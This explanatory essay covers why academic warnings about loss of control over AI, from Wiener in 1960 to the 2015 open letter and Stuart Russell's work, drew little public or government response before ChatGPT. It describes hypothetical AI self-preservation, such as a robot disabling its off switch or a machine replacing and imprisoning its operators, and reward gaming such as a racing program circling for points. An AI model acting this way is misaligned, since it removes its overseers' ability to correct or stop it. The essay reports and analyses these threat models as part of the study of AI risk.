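# Why academic warnings about AI risk before 2023 gained little public attention

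## What were scientists warning about, and what would count as public traction?

For more than sixty years, a minority of mathematicians and computer scientists have warned that people might lose control of machines more capable than themselves. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued this publicly since 2013. In January 2015 thousands of people signed an open letter on making AI safe, including the three best-known researchers in deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, the dominant method in AI since about 2012). Newspapers reported these warnings, but public opinion and government policy barely changed. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within six months, researchers and executives had signed two more public warnings, a letter asking for a pause in training the most powerful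 systems and a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction. This time governments took notice. They may have done so because better-placed people were speaking, or because ChatGPT had made an old warning believable to the public.

### The worry and its early history

The central fear is loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop AI systems pursuing goals that harm people. At worst, this could cause human extinction or permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future, a danger known as existential risk.

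The argument starts from an ordinary engineering fault. *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, gives an example from a computer racing game. The developers trained a program to collect as many points as possible, assuming that points meant winning. The program went round in circles collecting points instead of racing. Nobody was harmed, and the developers could change the reward and start again.

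If the system can predict what the people around it will do and plans well, it will treat the off switch as an obstacle. Whatever its goal, it will achieve less of it if someone switches it off or rewrites the goal. This doesn't require malice or a survival instinct, because staying on is just a step towards the points, or towards the paper clips in the thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous in 2014. A mistake in the goal, which was trivial in the racing game, becomes hard to fix because the system is good at pursuing the goal it was given. The argument could fail at either step, because developers may learn to specify goals properly, or capable systems may not plan in this single-minded way.

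Norbert Wiener had made most of these warnings by 1960. He was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) cited as evidence the checkers programs of the day, which learned from past games and could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Within checkers, the programmer no longer had complete control over them.

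Wiener worried most about speed, because a machine that acts faster than people can follow may do its damage before they know to turn it off. He imagined a bottle factory run for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsellable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener argued that anyone who starts such a machine had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. He also thought this would get harder as machines became more capable, and compared the problem to slavery, where a master wants a slave who is both intelligent and obedient but cannot have both completely.

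Wiener was famous, and the press covered his warnings. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces headlines of the time, including "Machines That Think Held Evil". It also reproduces a headline about IBM experts who saw no threat, which reported the reply by Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program. In *Science* in September 1960, Samuel objected that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that its apparent intentions are the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the technology neither a myth nor a threat to man.

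A machine can be dangerous without a will of its own, so Samuel's objection, which people still make, is weaker than it sounds. Wiener's bottle factory causes trouble by doing what its owner told it to do. Samuel was right that everything in the machine traces back to the programmer, but the programmer may not have foreseen it all. Later researchers located the danger in what Samuel called "subsidiary intentions." The deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, whom Brookings quotes, expects a generally intelligent system to work out its own subgoals from whatever goal its developers set, and he considers survival the most dangerous of them.

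I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing during the war, added the idea of runaway improvement. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. If that is right, people may have little time to notice a badly chosen goal and fix it.

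Good was not yet a pessimist in 1965. He began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by declaring that human survival depended on building such a machine early, and he guessed fairly accurately that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He called it the last invention that man need ever make. The documentary maker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote this line tend to omit its ending, a condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell its makers how to control it.

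By 1970 Good was writing about the off switch. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, by Luke Muehlhauser (writing as lukeprog, 2012), reprints the passage in a timeline of early arguments. Good suggested that the machine could recommend its own operators and recommend that they be paid well. Later it could replace them with robots and have its opponents ridiculed or, if necessary, imprisoned. He hoped people would thoroughly discuss the safeguards by 1980. In 1998, in a biographical note for an award ceremony, he wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction". Nobody read the note aloud, and Barrat thinks that probably only Good's assistant knew it existed.

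By 2008 the idea of an intelligence explosion had a popular following, and the main association of AI researchers, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), decided to respond. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, convened a panel of 25 researchers and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's published terms of reference cite Good and include concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences". In late February 2009 most of the panel met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to settle how to handle the new techniques for modifying genes.

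In 2009 the most authoritative voices in AI were telling the public not to worry, partly because AI was not yet very capable. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" among the panellists about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. The panellists saw value in research on verifying how complex systems behave, but the group that dealt with control also suggested telling people outside the field how unlikely the radical outcomes were. The co-chairs also explained why they did not feel the urgency that biologists had felt in 1975. Genetics was then moving so fast that researchers had recently halted some of their own experiments, whereas AI had progressed steadily at a pace that its own practitioners found somewhat disappointing.

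The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) ran on the front page, but despite the headline, it reported that the scientists had generally discounted centralized superintelligence and had talked more about criminals, jobs and robots that kill. A post on a computer-science blog, *The Singularity* (2009), likened the article to bad science fiction. The blogger knew several of the panellists, including David McAllester, who chaired the group on control and had told him that computers might out-think people within a couple of decades and would definitely do so eventually. Although the panel was sceptical overall, its members evidently disagreed somewhat.

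### Four measures of public traction

Public traction is the effect of a warning outside its own field. It takes several forms, and success in one does not guarantee success in another. Wiener's warning made headlines, and Asilomar made the front page fifty years later, but either could still have failed to gain traction in other ways.

Media scholars have long distinguished some of these forms. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw's (2004) review of that research separates how the news media rank issues, how the public ranks the same issues in surveys, and the agenda of policymakers. These distinctions provide three of the measures needed for AI. Press coverage is how much journalists report a warning and how prominently they place it. Issue priority is how highly people rank the problem against others. Government action is what states do about the problem through laws, budgets, new institutions or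 international agreements.

The fourth measure, public belief, is the share of people who tell pollsters that the risk is real or that it worries them. It is listed separately because so many polls on AI measure only this. Agreeing with a pollster takes no effort. A voter can sincerely agree that AI might be catastrophic and still care more about rent, and a politician who sees both answers will respond to the concern about rent.

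The extinction statement of May 2023 shows how much the measures of traction can differ. Its single sentence says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of respondents agreed with it in a 2023 national poll of voters, a strong result for public belief. Government action was less consistent. International AI conferences concentrated on safety in 2023 and 2024, but Brookings observed that policymakers moved away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit. The poll doesn't measure issue priority, because it didn't ask respondents to rank AI risk against other issues.

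### Messengers or timing

According to the messenger explanation, the warnings gained public attention in 2023 because more credible or more prominent people gave them. If so, the public and politicians would still have ignored the warnings after ChatGPT if only philosophers and enthusiasts had given them. According to the timing explanation, events had made the warnings believable, whoever gave them. In that case, people should have taken the same message from the same speaker more seriously after those events than before.

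An August 2026 article in the online magazine Air Mail gave the bluntest version of the case for timing. It said that Russell had been warning since the 1990s and few people listened, but that after ChatGPT and its rivals arrived, everyone from Donald Trump to Xi Jinping was suddenly hearing him. This is a journalist's brief account with no measurement behind it, but the comparison is suited to testing the effect of timing because the speaker is the same before and after ChatGPT.

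The messenger and timing explanations can both be true, and they are hard to separate because the events that changed the audience also changed the speakers. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides looking back at the Asilomar panel after five years, Selman recalled that in 2009 the warnings had come from outside AI and had struck the researchers as too alarmist. He added that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was "starting to work (finally!)" after more than fifty years. The two explanations therefore describe one chain of causes, in which researchers see the systems improve, some of them start to worry, and the warning then comes from inside the field.

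Deep learning's success also makes its researchers famous, so people take the same warning from the same researcher more seriously after that success than before it.

A clean test would present the same warning under different names to people who had all lived through the same events. Researchers can do that with a survey, but historical cases allow only rougher comparisons, three of which are worth making.

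Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, two of the three deep-learning researchers behind the 2015 letter, also signed the 2023 extinction statement. If their authority explained the attention the statement received, the 2015 letter should have drawn considerable attention too. The comparison is imperfect because they won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, between the two warnings, and the 2023 statement is far blunter about extinction.

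The attention Russell received before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gives a tighter comparison, because he was an established professor giving much the same warning throughout. A jump after the release would favour timing as the explanation, but not conclusively. By mid-2023 Hinton and Bengio were also giving warnings, and some of the new attention to Russell may have come through them.

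Polls taken between ChatGPT's release and the pause letter of March 2023 avoid that problem, because people could already try the chatbot but the new open letters had not yet appeared. If concern was already rising in those four months, the letters cannot have started the rise, but if it stayed flat until they appeared, the messengers look much more important. Comparable polls are hard to find, however. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a few surveys that repeated the same questions over several years, and concern about AI's risks appears to have risen across them, but a trend over years cannot show which month the rise began. One pollster's figure also cannot be substituted for another's. When asked about the exact sentence in the extinction statement, 70% of voters agreed, while *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports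 about 40% agreement among Harvard undergraduates. A gap that wide between two groups could easily hide the effect of a chatbot or a letter, or be mistaken for one.

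## What did the 2015 open letter ask for, and how was it received?

The open letter of January 2015 grew out of a private conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January. It was held by the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run organisation that had started the year before and worked on reducing existential risks. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Russell, Horvitz and Selman on the organising committee, along with the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the three founders of DeepMind, the London AI company that Google had bought a year earlier. Horvitz and Selman had chaired the sceptical Asilomar panel of 2009. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped to pay for the event.

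The organisers invited no journalists and promised that nobody would share a participant's remarks without permission. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reported that roughly 70 researchers attended. Between a session on jobs and another on law, the participants discussed when human-level AI might arrive and whether an intelligence explosion was "science or fiction". Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and Tesla, spoke about the intelligence explosion.

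The participants evidently didn't think the subject was absurd. Most of the AI researchers there guessed that human-level AI would come before 2060, according to the news site Pressenza. That week, the Cambridge research centre CRASSH gave the public a more soothing estimate, saying human-level AI was "decades away, or possibly even centuries".

### What the signatories asked for

The institute released the letter, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", on Sunday 11 January. Most of its four paragraphs are optimistic. The first lists recent successes in areas such as speech recognition and driverless cars. In the second, the signatories suggest that AI might help to eradicate disease and poverty, and give their only warning, that researchers should work out how to gain these benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". In the third, they recommend "expanded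 research" to make AI systems robust and beneficial, and add that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The fourth repeats that the research is timely and that people can start on it now.

The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reproduces the full text of the open letter, which does not contain the words "risk", "danger" or "extinction". The signatories did not predict a catastrophe, ask for regulation, or say who should pay for the research.

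The darker material was in an attached paper, a later version of which appeared in AAAI's journal, AI Magazine, at the end of the year. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) divides research into short-term and long-term priorities. The short-term part opens with economics and law. It covers which jobs machines will take first, who is liable when a driverless car crashes, and whether anyone could define autonomous weapons precisely enough to ban them. The paper presents these as questions for study and doesn't propose answers.

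Russell and colleagues then set out four areas of computer science. Verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. Such a proof shows how the system will behave if its environment matches certain assumptions, so a verified system can still do harm if those assumptions are wrong or if nobody wanted the specified behaviour. Validity means avoiding such unwanted behaviour in a system that meets its formal requirements. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner is told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the same dirt and clean it up. Security means keeping attackers from manipulating the system, and control means that people can still correct it once it is running.

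The long-term part covers the same four areas for systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks, and includes the argument that a capable system will treat its off switch as an obstacle. Russell and colleagues recommended work on "corrigible" systems, which don't resist when people switch them off or repurpose them. They also wanted research on secure containers for AI systems that might misbehave, and on the intelligence explosion, although they quoted the Asilomar panel's scepticism about such an explosion.

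"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", the document attached to the letter, did not claim that superintelligent systems were likely. It argued that the chance of building them only had to be more than negligible to justify the research, just as a modest amount of home insurance makes sense for a house that will probably never burn down. Some people had called the agenda "anti-AI", which the document "vigorously" contested. Off switches and superintelligence were discussed only in the attachment, not in the letter itself.

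### Who signed

More than 70 people had signed the letter by the day of its release, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). When AI Magazine reprinted the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), its editor counted nearly 7,000 signatories, including artists, filmmakers and health-care professionals. The institute's page later showed 11,251. Because anyone could sign online, these totals are weak evidence of scientific opinion, and the names at the top of the list are more informative.

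AI Magazine printed the earliest signatories in order. Russell comes first, followed by Tom Dietterich (then president of AAAI), Horvitz and Selman. DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, are sixth to eighth. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, is 11th, followed by Hinton and Bengio, with whom he later shared the Turing Award. Musk is 37th and the physicist Stephen Hawking is 46th.

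The field's leaders signed the letter, but signing committed them to little. The caption of the conference photograph does not name LeCun, Hinton or Bengio, so they may well have signed without attending. In October 2015 Dietterich and Horvitz, listed second and third among the signatories, published *Rise of Concerns About AI*. They thought computer scientists should study loss of control, but they judged the risks "very small and far in the future". They urged colleagues to concentrate on nearer problems, such as software bugs, cyberattacks and awkward handovers between automatic systems and human operators.

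### Hawking and Musk in the headlines

Journalists already had a story about AI when the letter appeared. In May 2014, Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and a fourth author published an article in The Independent about highly intelligent machines. They wrote that dismissing such machines as science fiction would be a mistake, "potentially our worst mistake in history", according to a University of Nottingham blog.

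Musk went further on 24 October, when an audience member at MIT asked him about AI. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reported that he called it probably humanity's "biggest existential threat" and said he increasingly favoured regulatory oversight, perhaps at the international level. Fortune quoted another of his phrases in its headline, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (2014).

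Hawking's warning came on 2 December. When the BBC asked him about the new software that helped him speak, he replied that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He expected such a system to redesign itself ever faster, while slow biological evolution held people back. BBC News' *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* balanced his warning with the view of Rollo Carpenter, the creator of a chatbot, who believed that people would stay in charge for a decently long time.

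Six weeks later many journalists covered the letter as a continuation of the same story. BBC News ran the headline *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, though the letter contained no such pledge. The article named only Hawking and Musk among the signatories and repeated Hawking's remark about the end of the human race. AFP's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) named Hawking, Musk and Tallinn, and described the other signatories as top minds from certain universities and companies. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others call for research* also led with Hawking and Musk, and ITPro's *Stephen Hawking signs open letter against AI "pitfalls"* named Musk just below the headline.

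Even a University of Washington notice about two of its own professors, *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015), mentioned that Hawking and Musk had also signed the letter.

Some journalists did mention the researchers. Statt (2015), in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* on the technology site CNET, mentioned DeepMind's founders, though under a dramatic headline. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* was the most careful report. It named LeCun, DeepMind's founders and Google's director of research, Peter Norvig, and explained the four research areas, but it still listed Hawking and Musk first. None of the reports by the BBC, AFP, The Register and CIO mentions Hinton or Bengio.

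A few articles can't establish how the whole press behaved, but the pattern is strong. The letter did get attention, and the institute listed 13 outlets as a sample of the coverage (Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*). But the public mostly heard that a physicist and the head of a car company were worried about AI.

Some writers noticed that the letter didn't fit the story. The Register's *Hawking and friends* (2015) called it "considerably more upbeat" than the warnings from Hawking and Musk. A contributor to the University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015) described it as "rather modest".

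The angriest response came from Popular Science, whose writer accused journalists of lying to their readers and of relying repeatedly on two men who were not AI researchers. He also interviewed some of the letter's organisers, who objected that week to newspapers making it sound more frightening than it was. Selman told him that the letter was partly meant to calm the hysteria, and that an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us". Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute, was alarmed that reporters had concentrated on superintelligence. She had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible people.

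### The money, and a second letter

On 15 January, four days after the letter's release, Musk announced that he would give the institute $10 million for research. He said that leading AI researchers considered AI safety important and that he agreed, according to Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015). Musk had been worried for months, so the letter is unlikely to have persuaded him of the danger, but it gave him something respectable to fund. The Christian Science Monitor headlined its story *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015). The Popular Science writer added an update conceding that he had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence.

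Most of Musk's money was for technical AI research, and the rest was for fields such as economics, law and policy, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER advisor Elon Musk funds $10M research programme* (2015). By July the institute had chosen 37 projects. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reports that they included a $136,000 study of how to keep AI weapons under human control and $1.5 million for a research centre that Oxford and Cambridge would run. The Open Philanthropy Project, a funder with close ties to effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good), also contributed.

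The institute published another open letter that July, which some accounts confuse with the January one. Its signatories wanted governments to ban offensive autonomous weapons that operate beyond meaningful human control, a demand the January letter did not include. The two are easy to confuse because Hawking and Musk signed both, and the January research paper also discusses autonomous weapons.

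The warnings had some influence on government policy documents, though such influence can fall far short of a law or a new institution. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) followed public statements about AI as an existential threat from 2014 to 2018 and traced their impact on policy documents in the EU, the UK and the US. He found that prestigious people from other fields had made the statements, and that AI experts were largely absent from the debate.

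### Did famous names fail in 2015?

Public policy barely changed after the letter, even though Hawking and Musk drew headlines and the leaders of deep learning had signed it. Famous names may not have been enough, which is what we would expect if ChatGPT made the difference later.

The 2015 letter is hard to compare with the warnings of 2023 because the message had changed. The pause letter's signatories warned that even the people building the new AI systems could not "understand, predict or reliably control" them, as quoted in spiked's *The problem with AI apocalypticism* (2023), and wanted laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months. The extinction statement put AI alongside nuclear war. A minister who fully agreed with the 2015 letter would have had nothing to do, except perhaps fund research. Judged by what its signatories requested, the letter quickly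 succeeded, so government inaction afterwards doesn't show that anyone had rejected it.

The signatories changed less than the message did. Russell, Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis and Legg signed both the 2015 letter and the 2023 extinction statement. LeCun signed only the first and later called the talk of doom "preposterously ridiculous", according to an article on The Living Library. New signatories in 2023 included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies did not exist in January 2015. Hawking had died in 2018, and Musk signed the pause letter but not the extinction statement, so the bluntest warning of 2023 lacked the two men who had dominated the coverage in 2015. Hinton and Bengio, whom reporters had overlooked in 2015, headed its list of signatories.

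Hawking's BBC interview is a fairer comparison to the extinction statement than the letter is. He was one of the best-known scientists alive, and his sentence about the end of the human race was at least as blunt as the statement. Musk had even asked for regulation. Their warnings did not have much effect on governments in 2014, which counts against the simplest version of the messenger explanation, in which prominence alone is enough. The public could still have been waiting to hear from people who built AI, since Hawking and Musk were not AI researchers, and some who were, such as Selman, were telling reporters not to worry.

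No pioneer of deep learning gave the blunt warning in 2015, so it's hard to know how the public would have taken it from them. Such a warning might also have attracted few signatories. People who feared superintelligence and people who thought that fear overblown could both sign the letter because the word "pitfalls" covered both groups' concerns, but Selman or Dietterich would probably have refused to sign a sentence about extinction. If so, the wording was mild partly because few leading researchers at the time were ready to sign anything stronger. Russell was the main exception, a leading AI researcher who was already giving the blunt warning in public.

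## What did Stuart Russell warn of, and who listened?

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig wrote the standard AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995). By 2023, 1,547 colleges and universities in 134 countries were using it, according to a profile in Time. Russell spent the first half of his career helping to make machines more capable, then began to ask in public what would happen if the field succeeded.

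Russell told the US Senate in July 2023 that he had worked mainly on the problem of control "over the last decade", according to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), though Air Mail dates his warnings to the 1990s. In August 2013 he organised and chaired a panel called "The Future of AI: What If We Succeed?" at IJCAI, a leading AI conference, in Beijing. Bryson (2013), in *IJCAI 2013 Panel*, recalled that she and other speakers had wondered who would turn up on a Friday afternoon, but the hall was full, fuller than for many of the main lectures. When someone asked what the panel recommended, she remembered Russell answering that AI researchers should get their act together as biologists had over biological weapons, and do better than the physicists. Sebastian Thrun, who had developed Google's driverless car, was extremely optimistic and seemed to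 want people not to be afraid. The profession was at least curious, though some deep-learning researchers later dismissed Russell as belonging to an older school.

Russell reached a much larger public on 1 May 2014, when The Independent ran an article he had written with Hawking, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek. In *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) used a new Johnny Depp film about a rogue AI to ask whether anyone was taking the risks of real AI seriously. In the near term they worried about weapons that choose their own targets, then about jobs, and further ahead about whether people could control AI at all. They imagined an alien civilisation announcing that it would arrive in a few decades, and humanity replying "OK, call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on". They complained that hardly anyone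 outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the problem, but they did not ask governments to do anything about it.

Hawking got most of the credit for Russell's warning. The Independent put Hawking's name first in its headline, TechRadar followed with *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control*, and Electronic Design with *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger*. Russell gave a public lecture in Cambridge a year later, and even its summary, quoted in *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI* (Krakovna, 2015), opened with the dire warnings of Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates. Most newspaper readers who came across Russell's argument in 2014 and 2015 would have seen it attributed to Hawking.

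Russell made the argument under his own name that November on Edge, a website where scientists debate. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had started a sceptical conversation there with *The Myth Of AI*. Russell's reply, *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), takes its title from a remark by the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who said on 11 September 1933 that anyone hoping for power from atoms was talking moonshine. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. The debate stayed among specialists. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had long worked on the same concerns, complained in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) that some contributors had probably not had time to read Bostrom's book.

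### From a fixed objective to a disabled off switch

The central claim of the Edge essay is mathematical. Russell pointed out that if the state of the world depends on *n* variables and a machine's objective includes only *k* of them, the machine will often set the rest to extreme values. Changing them carries no penalty and may slightly improve its results on the variables in the objective. If people care about one of the omitted variables, the result may be terrible even though the machine has done exactly what they asked.

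A robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee as fast as possible will ignore the price of the coffee, the state of the carpet and the comfort of the people in the queue. It will knock someone over if that saves a second. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then starved.

He also had a real example, the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. Their designers trained them to maximise clicks without accounting for the effect on users' opinions. Russell argued that people with extreme views are more predictable, so an algorithm can get more clicks by making its users more extreme. The evidence for this is weaker than his confidence might suggest. In his written testimony to the Senate, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he relied on theory, simulations and common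 sense, and explained that the companies' secrecy prevented large experiments.

A badly chosen objective would matter less if people could always turn the machine off. In his TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell (2017) applied the familiar off-switch argument to a robot sent to fetch coffee. He told the audience that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so the robot has a reason to disable its off switch before somebody uses it. He added that it might also taser other customers in Starbucks who could interfere.

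A robot has to take some account of who is pressing its off switch and why, and a simple rule that it must always obey the switch can't do that. Chris Anderson, who runs TED, suggested such a rule on stage, and Russell called it a terrible idea. He gave the example of a self-driving car with a five-year-old inside. Nobody wants a small child to be able to shut the car down in traffic.

### Machines that are unsure what people want

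Russell's remedy was to stop giving machines fixed objectives. He proposed three principles: a machine's only aim should be to realise human preferences, it should start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and it should learn about them mainly from the choices people make. In his view, the uncertainty makes the machine safe.

To take an example with invented numbers, suppose the robot can get the coffee in time only by pushing to the front of the queue. It estimates a 60% chance that its owner would be pleased on balance, worth 10 points, and a 40% chance that she would be appalled, worth −10. If it pushes in straight away, its expected score is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points. If it switches itself off, it gets 0. If it shows her what it is about to do and leaves the switch within her reach, she will stop it in the bad case, so its expected score is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 points.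 Leaving the switch alone therefore gives the robot its highest expected score.

In general, if *U* is the value of the action to the owner, a robot that waits can expect the average of max(*U*, 0), which is never lower than either 0 or the average of *U*. Russell and three colleagues at Berkeley worked out the theory in a 2016 paper, "The Off-Switch Game". That August he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) with a $5.6 million grant from the Open Philanthropy Project, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*.

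The same calculation shows how the remedy could fail. A robot that is certain the action is worth 10 points gains nothing by waiting. If its owner also presses the switch by mistake one time in ten, waiting is worth only 9, and the robot again has a reason to disable the switch. Safety therefore depends on the robot staying unsure for as long as it might be wrong, and on people knowing roughly what is good for them. Anderson asked what would stop the robot from deciding that knowledge was better than ignorance. Russell replied that it would become more certain only as it became more correct. That describes a well-designed robot, but it does not guarantee that anyone can build one.

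According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Russell was still asking at Oxford in February 2025 whether a system should serve the preferences of its designer, its user or everybody, and how much weight future generations should get. In 2022 his centre claimed only that such machines would be provably beneficial "under some conditions", and said it was in the first phase of turning the idea into a practical framework.

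### The audience he had before ChatGPT

Russell had a sizeable audience before ChatGPT, contrary to Air Mail's summary of those years, "No one much listened." An undated copy of the TED page shows 1,465,832 views of his 2017 talk, though some may have come after ChatGPT. His book for general readers, *Human Compatible*, came out in October 2019, and Chinese, Korean, Japanese, Turkish and Ukrainian translations followed within about two years. He gave 29 invited talks between mid-2020 and the end of 2021. More than 700 people, a record for the series, attended one of them, the Alan Turing Institute's annual lecture in May 2020. These figures come from his centre's own account, Russell (2022), in *CHAI Progress Report*. In the same period he debated AI's existential risk with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell on a podcast, appeared in a BBC Panorama documentary called "Are you scared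 yet, human?" and received an OBE from Prince William.

The BBC's 2021 Reith Lectures gave Russell his most prestigious platform. He was the first computer scientist to deliver them, according to CHAI's *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021). The four lectures covered jobs, military conflict and human behaviour as well as control of AI, and the BBC broadcast them that December on Radio 4 and the World Service. Russell and his staff claimed an audience in the tens of millions, but even a correct figure would not show how many listeners changed their minds, which would take polls to measure.

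The published responses were respectful and calm. Church Times' *Radio review* (2021) covered the lectures in the same column as a comedy programme, and its reviewer thought the study of AI offered "many syllabuses' worth of questions" for everyday philosophy. A commentator for APC, an association that works on internet policy, used the lectures to reflect on living with change, which the commentator compared to governments' advice to "learn to live with COVID". Neither response opened by treating the lectures as a warning that called for action. Two responses are a small sample, but they suggest that the audience found Russell's lectures interesting but not urgent.

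Russell's images spread more easily than his remedy, which takes several minutes and some arithmetic to understand. A post about *Human Compatible* on the forum LessWrong took its title, *You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead*, from his one-sentence joke about the robot. Its author also wrote that Netflix follows Russell's three principles quite well, because its recommendations adapt when a viewer's tastes change. Russell would hardly have agreed, since recommendation algorithms are his main example of a machine with a fixed objective.

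### Killer drones and the control problem

In 2013, after an email from Human Rights Watch, Russell also began to campaign for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Time. In 2017 he and the Future of Life Institute released "Slaughterbots", a short film in which swarms of palm-sized drones carrying explosives hunt down student protesters and congressmen. Danny Fortson, who interviewed him for a newspaper, found the film slightly ironic because Russell refuses to speak to journalists until they promise not to illustrate the article with a Terminator.

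The two causes are easy to confuse, but the film is about misuse, since its drones kill the people their owners want dead. A viewer could be terrified by it and still not know why a coffee robot would disable its off switch.

Weapons were easier to raise with diplomats, because there was a treaty to ask for and states were already discussing one at a UN forum in Geneva. Russell's *Progress Report* (2023), which covers the year to May 2023, lists his work on weapons separately, including keynote speeches in The Hague and Costa Rica, testimony to a House of Lords committee and dinner with two ambassadors in Geneva. Only one of the report's other dated entries for meetings with policymakers mentions existential risk. General audiences seem to have preferred the control problem. It was the subject of the TED talk and the book, and hardly any of the press items in the report are about autonomous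 weapons. There appears to be no published count comparing coverage of the two subjects.

### The same speaker after November 2022

No one seems to have independently counted Russell's press coverage either, before or after ChatGPT. The best substitute is the 2023 report's selection of 37 articles and interviews, nearly all with exact dates. Grouping them by date, with ChatGPT's release and the pause letter as dividing points, gives this pattern.

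| Period | Length | Items listed | Items per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 to ChatGPT's release | about 7 months | 5 | fewer than 1 |
| ChatGPT's release to the pause letter | 4 months | 9 | about 2 |
| Pause letter to the end of May 2023 | 2 months | 23 | about 11 |

The first rise supports the timing explanation, because Russell was already about as eminent in November 2022 as he was in March 2023. The second rise is much larger but harder to interpret. It followed the pause letter, which he had signed, and at least four of the items are about the letter or the pause. OpenAI had also released GPT-4 two weeks earlier, so the capabilities people could see had changed again. His centre chose the items and may have favoured recent ones, and a single interview on Sky television accounts for three of them. Still, only a very lopsided selection would produce a difference this large.

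The outlets changed too. The five items from before ChatGPT are an article in the journal *Daedalus*, two podcasts, a piece in the magazine of the Houses of Parliament and an article in Vox. By May 2023, Russell had been on CNN, and The Times, The Guardian and the Daily Express had all written about him. The Times quoted him comparing AI to an alien invasion. The Express focused more on a television presenter who panicked when he explained how easily he could frame her, a fear unrelated to loss of control.

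Governments turned to Russell earlier than the press did. Before ChatGPT, his centre had advised on draft rules in the EU and the US, and on 18 October 2022 he gave a lecture at the invitation of the Speaker of the House of Lords. But the dated policy meetings in the 2023 report all took place in 2023. Before the pause letter made the news, he took part in a Foreign Office consultation on existential risk on 17 January, met the State Department on 1 February and the French finance ministry on 13 February, and went to 10 Downing Street on 20 March. He met the staff of three US senators, including the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, on 14 April.

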